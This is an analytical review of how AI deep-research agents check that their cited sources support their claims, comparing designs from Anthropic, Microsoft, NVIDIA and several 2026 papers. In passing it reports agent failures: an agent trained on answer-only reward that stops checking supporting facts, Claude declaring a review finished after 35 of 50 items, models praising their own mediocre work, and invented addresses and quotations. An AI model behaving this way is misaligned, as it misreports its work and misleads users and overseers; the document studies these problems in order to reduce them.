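Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining the Evidence* that rewarding only correct answers led an agent to support fewer of the facts behind them. They used questions that require a chain of facts, and broke each into an average of about ten statements that a complete solution should establish. The cited pages supported an average of 6.2 of these statements before reinforcement learning, but 5.3 after training that rewarded only the final answer. The agent had learned to find an answer from a few of the clues without checking the rest. Adding a reward for supported statements that connect to the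 answer, given only when the answer was correct, raised the average to 6.6. Without the requirement that statements connect to the answer, agents were rewarded for facts that fitted one statement but had nothing to do with the answer. The comparison favours the new method because it uses the same measure that the reward was designed to raise. But accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of hard search questions, also improved when the agents had a long context, from 18.9% with the answer-only reward to 24.8% with the added reward.

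### Checking while the reasoning is still there

Some recent agents make checking an explicit step. In *AREX* (2026), the agent audits a provisional answer between rounds of research. It keeps the supported claims, identifies the conditions it has not yet met, and looks for evidence on those next. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents that answer questions about images. They learn to mark each search result as useful or not and give a short reason. A separate verifier supplies the correct marks during training, and the agents then work without it. These agents judge search results before they answer, which is easier than finding a fault in a sentence they have already written.

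This view is right only if an agent can notice its own unsupported sentences while the reasoning that produced them is still in its context. That reasoning may contain the original mistake, such as a misread timetable or a date remembered from training, and so make the sentence look justified. DR Tulu's higher scores do not show that an agent can do this, because the model may have learned to write fewer unsupported sentences without getting better at spotting them. A direct test would be to collect unsupported sentences from an agent's reports and have the same model judge each one twice, once with the full run in its context and once with only the sentence and the cited page. If the single-agent view is right, the model should do about as well with the full run as without it, but Cognition's experience with its code reviewer suggests it would do worse.

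## The view that a separate critic should check claims against the sources

Other developers give the checking to a separate critic with its own instructions, context and access to the sources. A writer that misread the CMA's case timetable may check its notes and find the same wrong date there. A critic given only the sentence about Amazon and the case page has to check the date against the timetable itself.

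The entailment test φ(passage, statement) partly answers Cognition's objection that hand-offs lose context. Its verdict depends only on the passage and the statement, so a critic that has both in full doesn't need the conversation with the user or the writer's reasoning. The statement does have to make sense alone, which "it closed the case that year" does not, and the critic needs the passage itself rather than a summary. It therefore matters a good deal whether a critic reopens the source, and systems that advertise a checking step differ on this.

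### Why the writer makes a poor checker

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), an introduction to running many agents from Claude Code, describes two tendencies that would hamper an agent checking its own report. One is "self-preferential bias", Claude's tendency to prefer its own findings, especially when it has to verify or grade them. The other is stopping early, as when Claude deals with 35 of the 50 items in a security review and declares the job finished. It could do the same when checking a report with 50 claims. Code that starts a new agent for each claim avoids both problems, because each agent has only one claim to check and no earlier findings of its own to prefer.

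That article has no measurements. A longer account from March 2026, about using Claude to design web pages and build applications, is more specific about what separation fixes. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was lenient too. It identified real problems but reasoned its way to approving the work anyway, and it tended to test only the obvious cases. The engineer who built the system read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading was reasonable. The account supports using a separate evaluator because tuning one to be sceptical worked, and was far easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

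In one comparison, a single agent and the full system each built a program for making video games. The single agent's program looked finished, but characters responded to the controls only in the full system's program. The full system had a planner as well as an evaluator, worked on one feature at a time and cost over 20 times as much, so the comparison is weak evidence for the effect of the evaluator alone. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the newer model could do reliably by itself, but it remained useful for harder parts of the work. A critic's value therefore depends on the model it is checking, and results from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

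An evaluator testing a game can also press a key and see that a character does not move, whereas a critic of a report has no such test and has to read the source and judge what follows from it. If the writer misread the source, the critic is relying on the same skill that failed.

### Anthropic's Research: attribution without verification

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes its Research feature. A lead agent analyses the question and saves its plan outside its context, because the system truncates contexts longer than 200,000 tokens and could cut the plan. The lead agent then starts subagents, usually three to five at a time, which act as researchers. Each gets an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and limits on its task. When earlier instructions gave only a short phrase about the semiconductor shortage,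 one subagent explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

The subagents search in parallel, evaluate what they find and return it to the lead agent. The lead agent combines the findings and either orders more research or moves on to the report. A CitationAgent then receives the report and the documents and identifies where citations belong.

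Anthropic writes that this last step ensures all claims are "properly attributed to their sources", but does not describe the CitationAgent rejecting a claim, returning one to the lead agent or fetching a page again. The example prompt for this agent requires it to reproduce the report exactly and add only citations. The agent could leave a doubtful claim uncited, but it could not correct or delete the claim.

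Attribution and verification are different tasks. To attribute a sentence s, an agent looks through the available documents and picks the one that fits best,

d* = the document d with the highest match(d, s).

To verify the sentence, an agent has to compute φ(d*, s), which may be 0, because some document always fits best even if none establishes the sentence. The CMA's case page is an excellent match for the sentence about Amazon, since both concern the same regulator, company, commitments and closure. An agent that only had to place a citation would be right to choose that page, but one that had to verify the sentence would reject the sentence's date. *Deep FinResearch Bench* records the mismatch but not which stage of the system produced it, so the example shows an error that a citation step can miss, but not whether one did.

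Adding citations at the end can even hide an unsupported claim. Suppose a model writes a figure from its training data into the report. A careful reader will doubt the figure while it has no citation, but once an agent cites a page on the same subject, the figure looks as if the system found it there. The agent may notice the problem while placing the citation, but looking for such problems isn't its task.

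*PANINI-DR* (2026) keeps the two tasks separate. In one example, a researcher must find out who was president on the date of a signing. Ordinary code first checks that the proposed answer is of the right type and has the required evidence attached. The answer "Ronald Reagan", with a page about his presidency as evidence, could pass that check. A Verifier agent then judges whether the cited evidence supports the answer and distinguishes it from plausible alternatives. The answer must pass both checks, and Reagan fails the second because he was not in office on that date. The Verifier explains what is missing, and the researcher can gather more evidence or propose someone else, up to a fixed number of attempts. Each check concerns one sub-question, so the system can run many of them in parallel before it writes a report.

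When Anthropic evaluates Research, a judge model checks whether each report's claims match the sources and whether its citations match the claims. It also grades completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. Anthropic tried several specialised judges, but a single prompt that produced a score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail grade was the most consistent and agreed best with people's judgments. Anthropic used these grades to compare versions of the system, and its account does not describe them as a test that a user's report has to pass. Human testers still found faults that the automatic evaluation missed, including the system's preference for content farms (sites written to rank highly in search results) over academic papers and personal blogs.

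In the same article's best-known result, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation. This is evidence for searching in parallel, but the article gives no separate figure for citations. The team probably also read far more than the single agent, since Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically use almost four times as many tokens as its single agents. On BrowseComp, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance.

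### Critique: another company's model as reviewer

In March 2026, Microsoft added a feature called Critique to Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. One model plans the task, searches and writes a draft, and a model from another company reviews the draft before the user sees it. According to Microsoft's help page, OpenAI's GPT writes the draft and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. Critique has been in preview since March, and general release is planned for December 2026, according to the Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *RM558538* (2026).

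*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) lists three things that the reviewer looks at:

- whether the sources are reputable and suit the subject
- whether the report covers the whole request and offers relevant insights
- whether every key claim has a reliable source and a precise citation

The reviewer then writes an improved version, which becomes the final report. It has much more freedom than Anthropic's CitationAgent, since it can correct or drop a claim, make better use of a source, or add material. The announcement describes this as strengthening the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author". That is hard to reconcile with a reviewer that fills gaps in coverage, since filling them means writing new text. The published design has no further critic to check that text.

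It is also unclear how the reviewer checks the third point. gauravanand calls the standard "strict evidence grounding" but does not specify whether the reviewer opens each cited page and compares it with the claim, or works from the draft and whatever the first model collected. The difference matters because a reviewer without the case page could confirm that the sentence about Amazon cites an official source, but not that the source supports the sentence.

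Microsoft tested Critique on *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten fields, based on requests by Perplexity's users. Researcher answered every task five times, and GPT-5.2 graded the reports. Reports produced with Critique scored 3.33 points higher than those from Researcher running on a single model for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 higher for presentation and 2.58 higher for factual accuracy. Citation quality also improved, mainly because the reports made better use of the sources they already had. All four gains were statistically significant. The improvement was significant in eight of the ten fields, but not for academic questions or searches for a single obscure fact.

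The overall score was 7.0 points higher than that of Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the original *DRACO* results. That comparison is between two companies' entire products, including their search tools, so the comparison with single-model Researcher is a better measure of the reviewer's effect.

Even there, a higher score for factual accuracy need not mean that the reviewer found errors. Each *DRACO* task has a list of criteria with weights, and the judge decides whether the report meets each one. The score is

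(sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights),

limited to the range from 0 to 1 and expressed as a percentage. Negative weights penalise particular faults. But of the 20.5 criteria for factual accuracy in an average task, 20.1 are positive, and each names something that the report should state correctly.

Suppose a task has 20 such criteria of equal weight and a draft meets 12, for a score of 60%. The score rises to 65% if the reviewer corrects a wrong figure that one of the criteria asks for. It rises by the same amount if the reviewer leaves every error in place and adds one missing fact that a criterion asks for. If the reviewer deletes three unsupported sentences that no criterion mentions, the score stays at 60%. On this scale, a gain of 2.58 points equals about half a criterion per report, and it could come from additions, corrections or both. Additions are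 a plausible part of it, given the larger gain in breadth and depth.

The *DRACO* citation criteria mostly reward a report for citing primary documents. The published grading procedure includes no step in which the judge opens a cited page and compares it with the sentence that cites it, so the criteria don't settle whether a separate critic should check claims against the sources. Ding and colleagues know of no benchmark that checks every step from a claim to its citation, the source passage, and the reliability of the source. ReportBench, which builds its tasks from published survey articles, covers more of these steps than most because it checks cited statements against their sources and uncited ones against the web.

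Critique also makes three changes at once. It adds a second pass over the report, uses a different model for that pass, and gives that model instructions written for reviewing. The published comparison doesn't include a version in which GPT reviews its own draft in a fresh context, so the contribution of the second company's model is unknown. It also doesn't include a version in which a single model spends as much additional effort on the report. To show whether review improves how well the sources support the claims, it would be most useful to add the citation precision of the same reports before and after review.

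The same announcement introduced Council, in which an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report and a judge model summarises where the reports agree and differ. The comparison can alert a user to a doubtful date if only one report has it wrong. However, it does not check either report against its sources, and two reports can agree because both relied on the same mistaken page.

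### Claude Code's /deep-research: three skeptics for every claim

Claude Code has a built-in command, /deep-research, that places the critics before the writer. Anthropic's documentation explains that it searches from several angles, fetches and cross-checks sources, and writes a cited report from which it has removed the claims that failed the check. (Claims that the critics could not check, for example because of a technical error, appear as unverified.) The documentation does not go into the rules, but users can view the script. *Trying Dynamic Workflow in Claude Code*, a blog post, reproduces the version that came with Claude Code 2.1.154. It works as follows:

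1. One agent turns the question into five search queries, for instance one for recent news and one for opposing views.
2. Five agents run the queries in parallel, and each returns its four to six most relevant results.
3. Code removes duplicate addresses and limits the number of pages to about 15. An agent reads each page, rates the quality of the source and extracts two to five claims that evidence could refute, each with a direct quotation.
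4. Code ranks the claims by their importance to the question and then by source quality, and keeps the top 25.
5. Three skeptics examine each claim separately and try to refute it. Two refutations remove the claim.
6. One agent merges the remaining claims, rates how certain they are and writes the report.

A skeptic sees the user's question, the claim, the quotation, and the source's address and quality rating. It checks whether the quotation supports the claim or the claim overreaches, and whether a web search turns up credible evidence against it. It also checks whether the source is good enough for so strong a claim, and whether the information is out of date or is marketing. If uncertain, the skeptic must vote to refute the claim. It cannot reword a claim, so a sentence with two correct facts and one wrong date is either kept with the error or dropped along with the correct facts.

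The checklist does not include reopening the page. A skeptic has the address and may fetch the page, but its instructions direct it to examine the quotation and search for contrary evidence. Suppose the agent that read the CMA's page extracted the claim that the case closed in February 2024. If it quoted the full line of the timetable, the skeptics would see "3 November" and refute the claim. If it quoted only "investigation closed", the quotation would not contradict the date, and the skeptics would have to find the error by searching. The script also does not compare the quotation with the text of the page, so an invented quotation would look real to the skeptics.

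The vote rule can correct for an occasional bad verdict. If each skeptic independently refutes a bad claim with probability p, the probability that at least two of the three do so is

P = 3p² − 2p³.

If each skeptic catches 80% of bad claims (p = 0.8), the panel removes about 90% of them. If each skeptic wrongly refutes 20% of good claims, the panel removes only about 10% of those. But at p = 0.4, the panel catches 35% of bad claims, fewer than the 40% a single skeptic would catch. A majority vote makes the skeptics' more likely verdict even more likely. These figures assume that the skeptics err independently, which three copies of one model may not do.

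The panel should also vote to refute a claim that follows from its source if the source is weak, outdated or promotional. This makes the panel stricter than an entailment test, so the number of refuted claims is not a count of unsupported ones.

In *An autopsy of Claude Code's deep research*, Balic had Claude Code reconstruct the script of a later version, 2.1.170, and found the same rule. Balic then asked the system whether LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model with fewer resources, performs as well as full fine-tuning on models of a certain size. The agents extracted 77 claims, and the script passed 25 of them to the skeptics. The skeptics removed four, and the writer merged the other 21 into seven findings. The removed claims included some that a new variant of LoRA performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning.

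No skeptic checked the remaining 52 claims, and the script does not pass them to the writer. The limit of 25 therefore reduces coverage but does not let unchecked claims into the evidence. The finished report included a warning that the evidence on the largest models was thin and that some of its strongest claims relied on a blog. Balic notes that the script cannot act on such a warning, because it runs its steps once and never returns to the search.

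Another of Balic's questions came from *DRACO* and asked for a five-kilometre race with "bubble gum" in its title, held at a Californian amusement park. Four of the five searches led to the "Run Forrest Run" race by Bubba Gump, a restaurant brand named after the shrimp company in *Forrest Gump*. The skeptics kept the system from claiming that the brand's name means bubble gum. The report instead explained that the question probably contained a mishearing, named the race and gave the answer medium confidence. This is a good example of a critic limiting a claim to what the evidence supports, although a handful of runs cannot establish how often the votes are right.

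The skeptics judge claims that an agent has just extracted from one page, before the final agent writes the text that the user reads. The final agent works from the claims, the quotations and the skeptics' evidence, which is better material than a bare summary. But it also merges claims and draws conclusions from several of them, and no skeptic checks the result. Critique checks the finished prose, so it can catch an overstatement there.

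### DeepVerifier: small questions instead of a second attempt

A critic with access to the web can still check badly if it has to judge a whole piece of research at once. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that it will tend to redo the task from the beginning and make the same mistakes. Their system, DeepVerifier, relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, working out which competition cases Amazon has faced takes many searches, while checking whether the CMA's page gives February 2024 as the closing date only requires looking at that page.

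To find out where a critic should look, the researchers first collected mistakes. They ran an open-source research agent, Cognitive Kernel-Pro, on 90 tasks and had two annotators compare its failed attempts with solutions by people. The annotators listed 555 mistakes, which the researchers sorted into five classes and thirteen subclasses. The most common class was poor choice of sources, such as consulting the wrong evidence or relying on generic searches. Faulty reasoning was next, including premature conclusions, misreadings and overconfident claims.

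DeepVerifier uses this list in three stages. A decomposition agent summarises the original agent's run (runs in the collection of mistakes averaged 8.2 million tokens) and records the sources visited and the information taken from each. It compares the summary with the known types of mistake and notes suspicious steps. It then writes up to three yes-or-no questions, each with a source that can settle it. In the Amazon case, a suspicious step might be taking the date from a news story, and the next agent would be asked to check the regulator's timetable.

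A verification agent answers the questions, using web search and other tools. Its prompt contains only the source and the question, not the answer under review or the reasoning behind it, so it is closer to an uncommitted checker than the other two agents are. A judge then receives the original answer, the summary, the list of suspicious steps and the verification agent's replies. It scores the answer from 1 (completely incorrect) to 4 (completely correct), and the system rejects answers that score 1 or 2.

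Wan and colleagues tested the parts of the system on web-based questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. Recall in this test is the share of wrong answers that the critic rejected, and precision is the share of its rejections that were justified. These are measures of the critic and should not be confused with citation recall and citation precision. The published percentages correspond to 90 answers, of which 42 were wrong and 48 right, which gives these counts:

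| Version | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeepVerifier | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Without source checking | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 | 14.3% | 100.0% |
| Without decomposition | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 | 47.6% | 87.0% |

Without source checking, the critic missed 36 of the 42 wrong answers. It caught obvious failures, such as a run that had broken down, but accepted hallucinated facts and conclusions from secondary sources as long as the account of the run looked coherent. This is the strongest evidence among the four systems that a critic has to check the sources. All versions used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that had produced the answers, so the improvement from 6 to 30 wrong answers caught did not require another company's model.

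The case for decomposition is weaker. A critic that could use the web but had no targeted questions rejected 20 wrong answers, compared with 30 for the full system, but it also rejected seven fewer right ones. Overall, the full system judged 68 of the 90 answers correctly, and the version without decomposition judged 65 correctly. Small questions made the critic reject more answers, both wrong and right. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

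DeepVerifier can also return its objections to the original agent, which then tries again. On the web-based GAIA questions, accuracy rose from about 52% to a peak of about 63%. Most of the gain came in the first few rounds. After that, DeepVerifier found fewer wrong answers to fix but still rejected right ones, some of which the agent replaced with wrong ones. Across all GAIA questions, GPT-4.1 gained at most three points, from 29.5% to 32.5%, while Claude gained about eight.

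The evidence for cited reports is indirect. GAIA questions have short answers, and a right answer passes even if the agent found it on a page that does not support it. A DeepVerifier question may also use a source that the original agent never opened, which helps to establish the truth but does not test the citation. Wan and colleagues expect decomposition to extend naturally to reports, but a long report would need more questions. Three may be enough to expose a single wrong answer, but they would leave most of the report's claims unchecked.

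## The view that each claim should be tied to a passage before writing

A critic that starts from a finished report has to find the source of each claim before testing it, and a long report may contain hundreds of claims. Other developers want the system to record each claim's source while an agent is reading the passage. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which presents a group of agents that write scientific papers, argues that the link between a claim and its source is easy to record when an agent reads the evidence and "hard to recover later from fluent prose".

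Suppose a researcher agent opens the CMA's page on the Amazon case and saves a record containing the claim that the case closed on 3 November, the timetable line that shows this, and the page's address. The writer agent may state only what such records contain, and must cite a record's identifier in every sentence. If it then dated the closure to February 2024, the sentence would cite either a record with a different date or no record at all. Both faults are easy to find because nobody has to guess which of a hundred pages the date came from.

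Checking the sentence comes down to three questions:

1. Does the identifier lead to a source that the system retrieved?
2. Does the recorded passage appear in that source?
3. Does the passage establish the sentence, so that φ(passage, sentence) = 1?

Ordinary code can answer the first two by comparing text, which takes little compute and can be done for every sentence in the report. Only the last needs an entailment test, and the judge then reads one short passage instead of a whole page or many notes.

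Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that tracing claims to passages is becoming the bottleneck. An agent can write a report in minutes, but a careful reader then has to work out which passage supports each sentence, what the agent ignored and where the evidence conflicts. They propose measuring the effort this audit takes as well as the links between claims and passages.

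Some systems apply the rule less strictly. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes a system that proposes research ideas, in which every important claim must either trace back to a retrieved record or be marked as lacking one. The system can include earlier papers drawn only from the model's memory as background in its history of a method, but it must not cite them. If the evidence doesn't support a proposal, the run ends without one.

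### AI-Q's source registry

NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, part of the documentation for AI-Q, explains how code can answer the first question. While the agents work, the code intercepts every tool call and logs the addresses that the search tools return. For stored documents, it logs a key such as a file name and page number. When the orchestrator has finished the report, the code compares each cited web address with the log, using five rules:

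1. The cited address is identical to a logged one, either as written or after the code has put both into a standard form.
2. The cited address is the beginning of exactly one logged address, as when a model has cut off the end.
3. The cited address, in standard form, is the beginning of a logged address.
4. The cited address lies below a logged one, like a subpage, and the path has at least two parts.
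5. The site and path are the same, and the cited address contains some of the logged address's query parameters (the settings after the question mark) and no others.

If no rule applies, the code deletes the citation and records a reason, such as "url_not_in_registry". It also deletes shortened links, visibly truncated addresses and a few types of link that could be unsafe, then renumbers the remaining references. Its output lists the citations it kept and removed, so a developer can inspect each decision.

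Suppose AI-Q had written two of the sentences in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, after a search that returned the CMA's case page but nothing about Synopsys:

| Sentence | Cited address | Match in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CMA closed its Amazon investigation in February 2024 | The CMA's case page | Yes, under rule 1 | The citation stays |
| Synopsys's purchase of Ansys was worth $35 billion | An address that never existed | None | The code removes the citation and records "url_not_in_registry" |

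The code has applied its rules correctly, yet the reader gets a wrong date cited to a government page and a true statement with no source. A match proves only that an agent retrieved the page, not that the agent read it carefully or that the page supports the claim. Hirsch and colleagues measured a citation recall of only 58.7% for AI-Q. In their instructions to annotators, they called the log a "verified-sources registry", which could easily suggest that the code checks more than it does.

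The looser rules weaken even the proof that a cited page was retrieved. They presumably exist because models shorten or alter addresses when copying them. But as NVIDIA describes rule 3, a citation to a site's home page would pass if a search had returned any page on that site. Under rule 4, a model could add an invented ending to the address of the CMA's case page, and the citation would still match. The documentation gives no figures for how often the code keeps a bad citation or removes a good one.

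Testing whether a link opens leaves the same gap. *MIRA* (2026) presents a research agent whose reports must pass a check that they have enough references and that the references are reachable. The researchers reopened every reference in their sample reports, and all of them led to the cited pages, but their notes mark claims that are missing from the cited page or only partly on it. A registry would not catch these claims either, because it can detect only fabricated references, which *ReportBench* (2025) calls "citation hallucination".

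### How often agents invent addresses

Invented web addresses are still common enough to be worth removing. Rao and colleagues found large differences between systems. They counted a dead address as probably invented if the Wayback Machine had no copy of it, but the archive does not cover the whole web, so some addresses in the last column below may once have been real. The table shows five of their ten systems.

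| System | Addresses | Did not open | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |

The counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the study's headline total of 53,090 probably includes systems that Rao and colleagues left out of this analysis.

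Together, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that ran a simpler search. Rao and colleagues suggest that agents may combine patterns from several retrieved pages into plausible addresses that do not exist. However, Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the research agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented them less often than the simpler systems did on average. The combined rate therefore mostly reflects one product, which Google has since replaced.

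None of the dead links from four OpenAI models with search, including GPT-4o, had an archived copy, which suggests that the models were composing addresses without relying on search results. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI Deep Research led to pages that had once existed, so the agent had probably found them in an outdated search index. Rao and colleagues suspect, but could not confirm, that OpenAI restricts this agent to citing pages it has visited. They recommend such a restriction for other systems, which is essentially the argument for a registry. They excluded an earlier AI-Q system because its addresses looked as if it had not searched the web at all, so the study does not show how well AI-Q's registry works.

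Their own remedy is urlhealth, an 83-line tool that tests an address and looks it up in the archive if the page is missing. Three models answered 435 questions and could use the tool to correct their citations over several rounds. The share of addresses that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The true number of remaining dead links is probably somewhat larger. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open 600 such addresses from an earlier run, and 11% were dead. At that rate, the unclassified addresses would add one or two dead links per hundred addresses overall, more than the tool had counted.

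A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still did not work. AI-Q avoids this problem because its code deletes the citation without relying on the model. But deletion leaves the sentence without a source, while a capable model that receives a warning can look for a real one.

The two checks also test different things. A registry accepts a page the agent found in a search even if the page has since disappeared, while urlhealth rejects it. But urlhealth accepts any working address that a model generates from its training, even if no agent retrieved it. A system needs both checks to test whether its citations are genuine and usable.

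### Matching quotations

Code can answer the second question, whether the recorded passage appears in the source, if the record contains an exact quotation. It standardises spaces, capitals and quotation marks in the quotation q and the page text d, and then computes

m(q, d) = 1 if q appears word for word in d, and 0 otherwise.

If an agent invented the quotation "investigation closed in February 2024" for the CMA's case page, m would be 0 because those words are not on the page. The /deep-research script does not compare quotations with their source pages. Rao and colleagues list fabricated quotations as a separate problem but do not measure how common they are.

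The approach dates back at least to GopherCite, a 2022 system by Menick and others that learned to answer questions with word-for-word quotations from retrieved documents. Rao and colleagues report that 80% of its answers to a set of common search questions were both plausible and supported by the quotation. The other 20% were implausible, unsupported, or both, even though the quotations were genuine.

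A quotation can match the page but be too short to verify the claim. "Investigation closed" appears in the CMA's timetable, so m = 1, but it does not contain the date. A stricter program could require every number and date in a sentence to appear in its quotation. That would flag "February 2024", but also correct sentences that convert a currency or round a figure. It would not catch the overstatement in RARR's sentence about nostrils, where the number matches the source but the qualification is missing.

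### ClaimWriter: drafting from linked facts

All of these checks can run after a model has written the report, and a model can write a sentence first and find a source for it later. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wallat and others in which, for up to 57% of the citations from systems with retrieval, the model had produced the statement from memory and then cited a document that superficially matched it.

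Asking the model to cite as it writes may not be enough to prevent this. In a 2025 comparison by Saxena and others, human evaluators found a hallucination rate of 41% when models cited while writing and 37% when they added citations afterwards. The third view requires a larger change, in which the system collects the facts and their sources before it starts writing.

Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, presents a writer of this type, called ClaimWriter. It works in three steps, which might look like this for the question about Amazon:

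1. It extracts facts from the retrieved sources and keeps each one linked to its source. One fact would be that the CMA published its decision and closed the case on 3 November.
2. It derives an outline from the user's question and assigns the facts to its sections. The CMA fact would go into a section on Britain.
3. It drafts each section from the linked claims assigned to it.

The writer of the British section would thus have the date as a separate item with a source, and would not have to find it in a long set of notes. The design cannot prevent extraction errors. If the extraction step recorded February 2024, the report would give the wrong date with a link to the right page. But an entailment test at that step would be comparatively easy, since the claim is short and the passage is at hand.

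Wu also built an audit, ClaimProbe, which splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the system retrieved. It measures hallucination, misattribution (crediting a claim to the wrong source), citation handling, and necessary-fact recall (the share of necessary facts that the report includes). Necessary-fact recall differs from citation recall, which a report can raise by leaving out difficult facts. Wu found that strong systems could omit key evidence and misattribute claims while their scores on the usual quality criteria stayed stable.

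To test ClaimWriter, Wu took three existing research systems and replaced only the component that writes the report. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and necessary-fact recall rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Overall quality stayed largely the same. Better searching cannot explain the improvement, because the earlier steps were unchanged. The test is therefore stronger evidence than most comparisons between complete systems, which usually differ in several ways at once.

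The ratios do not show how many errors remain. A system that started with 18 hallucinated claims per hundred would end up with four to seven, which could still be too many in a report on medicine or law. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so a system whose recall rose 1.7-fold must have included fewer than 60% of the necessary facts before. The audit also works much like the writer. Both divide text into claims and link them to retrieved evidence, and the same researcher designed both, so an independent audit might find a smaller gain.

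The links also help when a source changes. If the CMA corrected its timetable, a system could update that fact and redraft only the sentences that depend on it. In Wu's test, ClaimWriter carried changed facts into the revised report more often than the other updating methods and was more cost-effective.

*Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes a stricter system for reports on statistical analyses. Before a language model is involved, a program builds a ledger of permitted claims. Each entry contains the claim's text and numbers, a pointer to the evidence, the direction of any effect and the strongest language the report may use. The program creates an entry only if its required fields lead to actual evidence. For example, it would not create a claim of a causal mechanism unless the record explicitly supported one. An auditing component then rejects any claim whose pointer fails, and another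 component uses the audit to set limits on the writing. Storing the permitted strength of language helps address overstatement, which a check of pointers or quotations would miss.

That system starts from the output of a statistical analysis, where an effect and its direction already have labelled fields. Web pages rarely have such fields, so systems for web research rely more on models. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) instructs its writing agent to map each chapter of the outline to evidence and to cite that evidence with tokens. The agent must record gaps and conflicts, and may not use common sense to fill in missing data or dates. These rules are sensible, but a model can disobey them, so they are less reliable than a program that prevents a citation by refusing to create the entry.

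### Whether synthesis survives

A sentence without a recorded passage is easy to spot, but it may well be true. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), an auditor checks whether the full record of a financial agent's run supports a claim in its answer, then looks for outside evidence if the record is insufficient or contradictory. Between 43% and 91% of the claims flagged as ungrounded were correct. The benchmark therefore reserves the word "hallucination" for ungrounded claims that outside evidence refutes. A system that deleted every sentence without a passage would lose a lot of accurate information.

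Some of those true claims probably came from the model's training, and others may be conclusions that the agent drew from several sources. Losing such conclusions would seriously weaken a research report, because people read it partly for comparisons and explanations that no single page contains. A writer allowed only to restate recorded facts could produce an accurate list with little explanation of what the facts mean together.

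The problem is manageable when the conclusion is a calculation. Suppose one page puts a firm's investment in AI at $1 billion, another puts its annual revenue at $50 billion, and the report states that the firm is investing 2% of its revenue. Writing p₁ and p₂ for the two passages and s for the sentence, the entailment test gives

φ(p₁, s) = 0, φ(p₂, s) = 0, but φ(p₁ and p₂ together, s) = 1.

A system that accepts several passages per claim can keep a sentence calculated from two passages if the record lists both passages and the calculation. A system that requires a single passage would reject it. *ScientistCrew* does something similar for the numbers in its papers. Each number has a "recipe", so a reviewer who doubts it can look up the line of code that computes it.

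A sentence such as "regulators increasingly prefer commitments to fines" is harder to tie to a passage, because dozens of recorded cases may bear on it and someone still has to decide which are comparable and how strongly to word the conclusion. *Provenance Before Prose* uses a ledger to fix the permitted conclusions before the model starts writing. That is a good safeguard in a statistical report, but in open-ended research the writer may notice a connection only while drafting, and would need a way to add it to the ledger with its evidence.

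One way to leave room for conclusions is to label them as inferences. *Paper Pilot* (2026), on a system for writing scientific manuscripts, separates claims into "grounded_fact" and "inference". For instance, the description of Paper Pilot as an expert system is an inference from the target journal, the subject and the way the system asks for approval. The labels record where a claim came from but do not guarantee that it is right. Paper Pilot treats anything the manuscript's owner directly supplies as grounded, and a model could evade the rule by labelling any unsupported sentence an inference. The inference label is more useful if the record also lists the facts behind the inference, so that a critic can check whether it follows from them.

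Another approach is to preserve the relations between facts. *EviReport*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, organises evidence into compact, traceable units and gives the writer connected groups of them that are relevant to the question. This may help with comparisons, since the writer does not have to work out again how items in a flat list are related. Liu, Li and colleagues mainly object to drafting a long report in one go because core facts go missing and numbers drift, which are failures of synthesis as much as of citation.

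The available evidence does not show a large loss of quality. Wu found that quality was "largely" preserved, but also that quality scores can stay stable while a report omits key evidence. The scores might also stay stable when a report loses a good comparison.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research*, report separate scores for different aspects of quality. In their system, PTAH, researchers give the writer packages of findings, evidence linked to claims, data and references. A verifier checks each package first and returns it to the researcher if the evidence does not support the claims, so the design also borrows from the view that favours a critic. On DeepResearch Bench, PTAH scored as follows against WebThinker, a single agent that writes text-only reports:

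| Measure | PTAH | WebThinker |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 42.97 | 44.63 |
| Insight | 44.32 | 43.26 |
| Following instructions | 46.71 | 46.86 |
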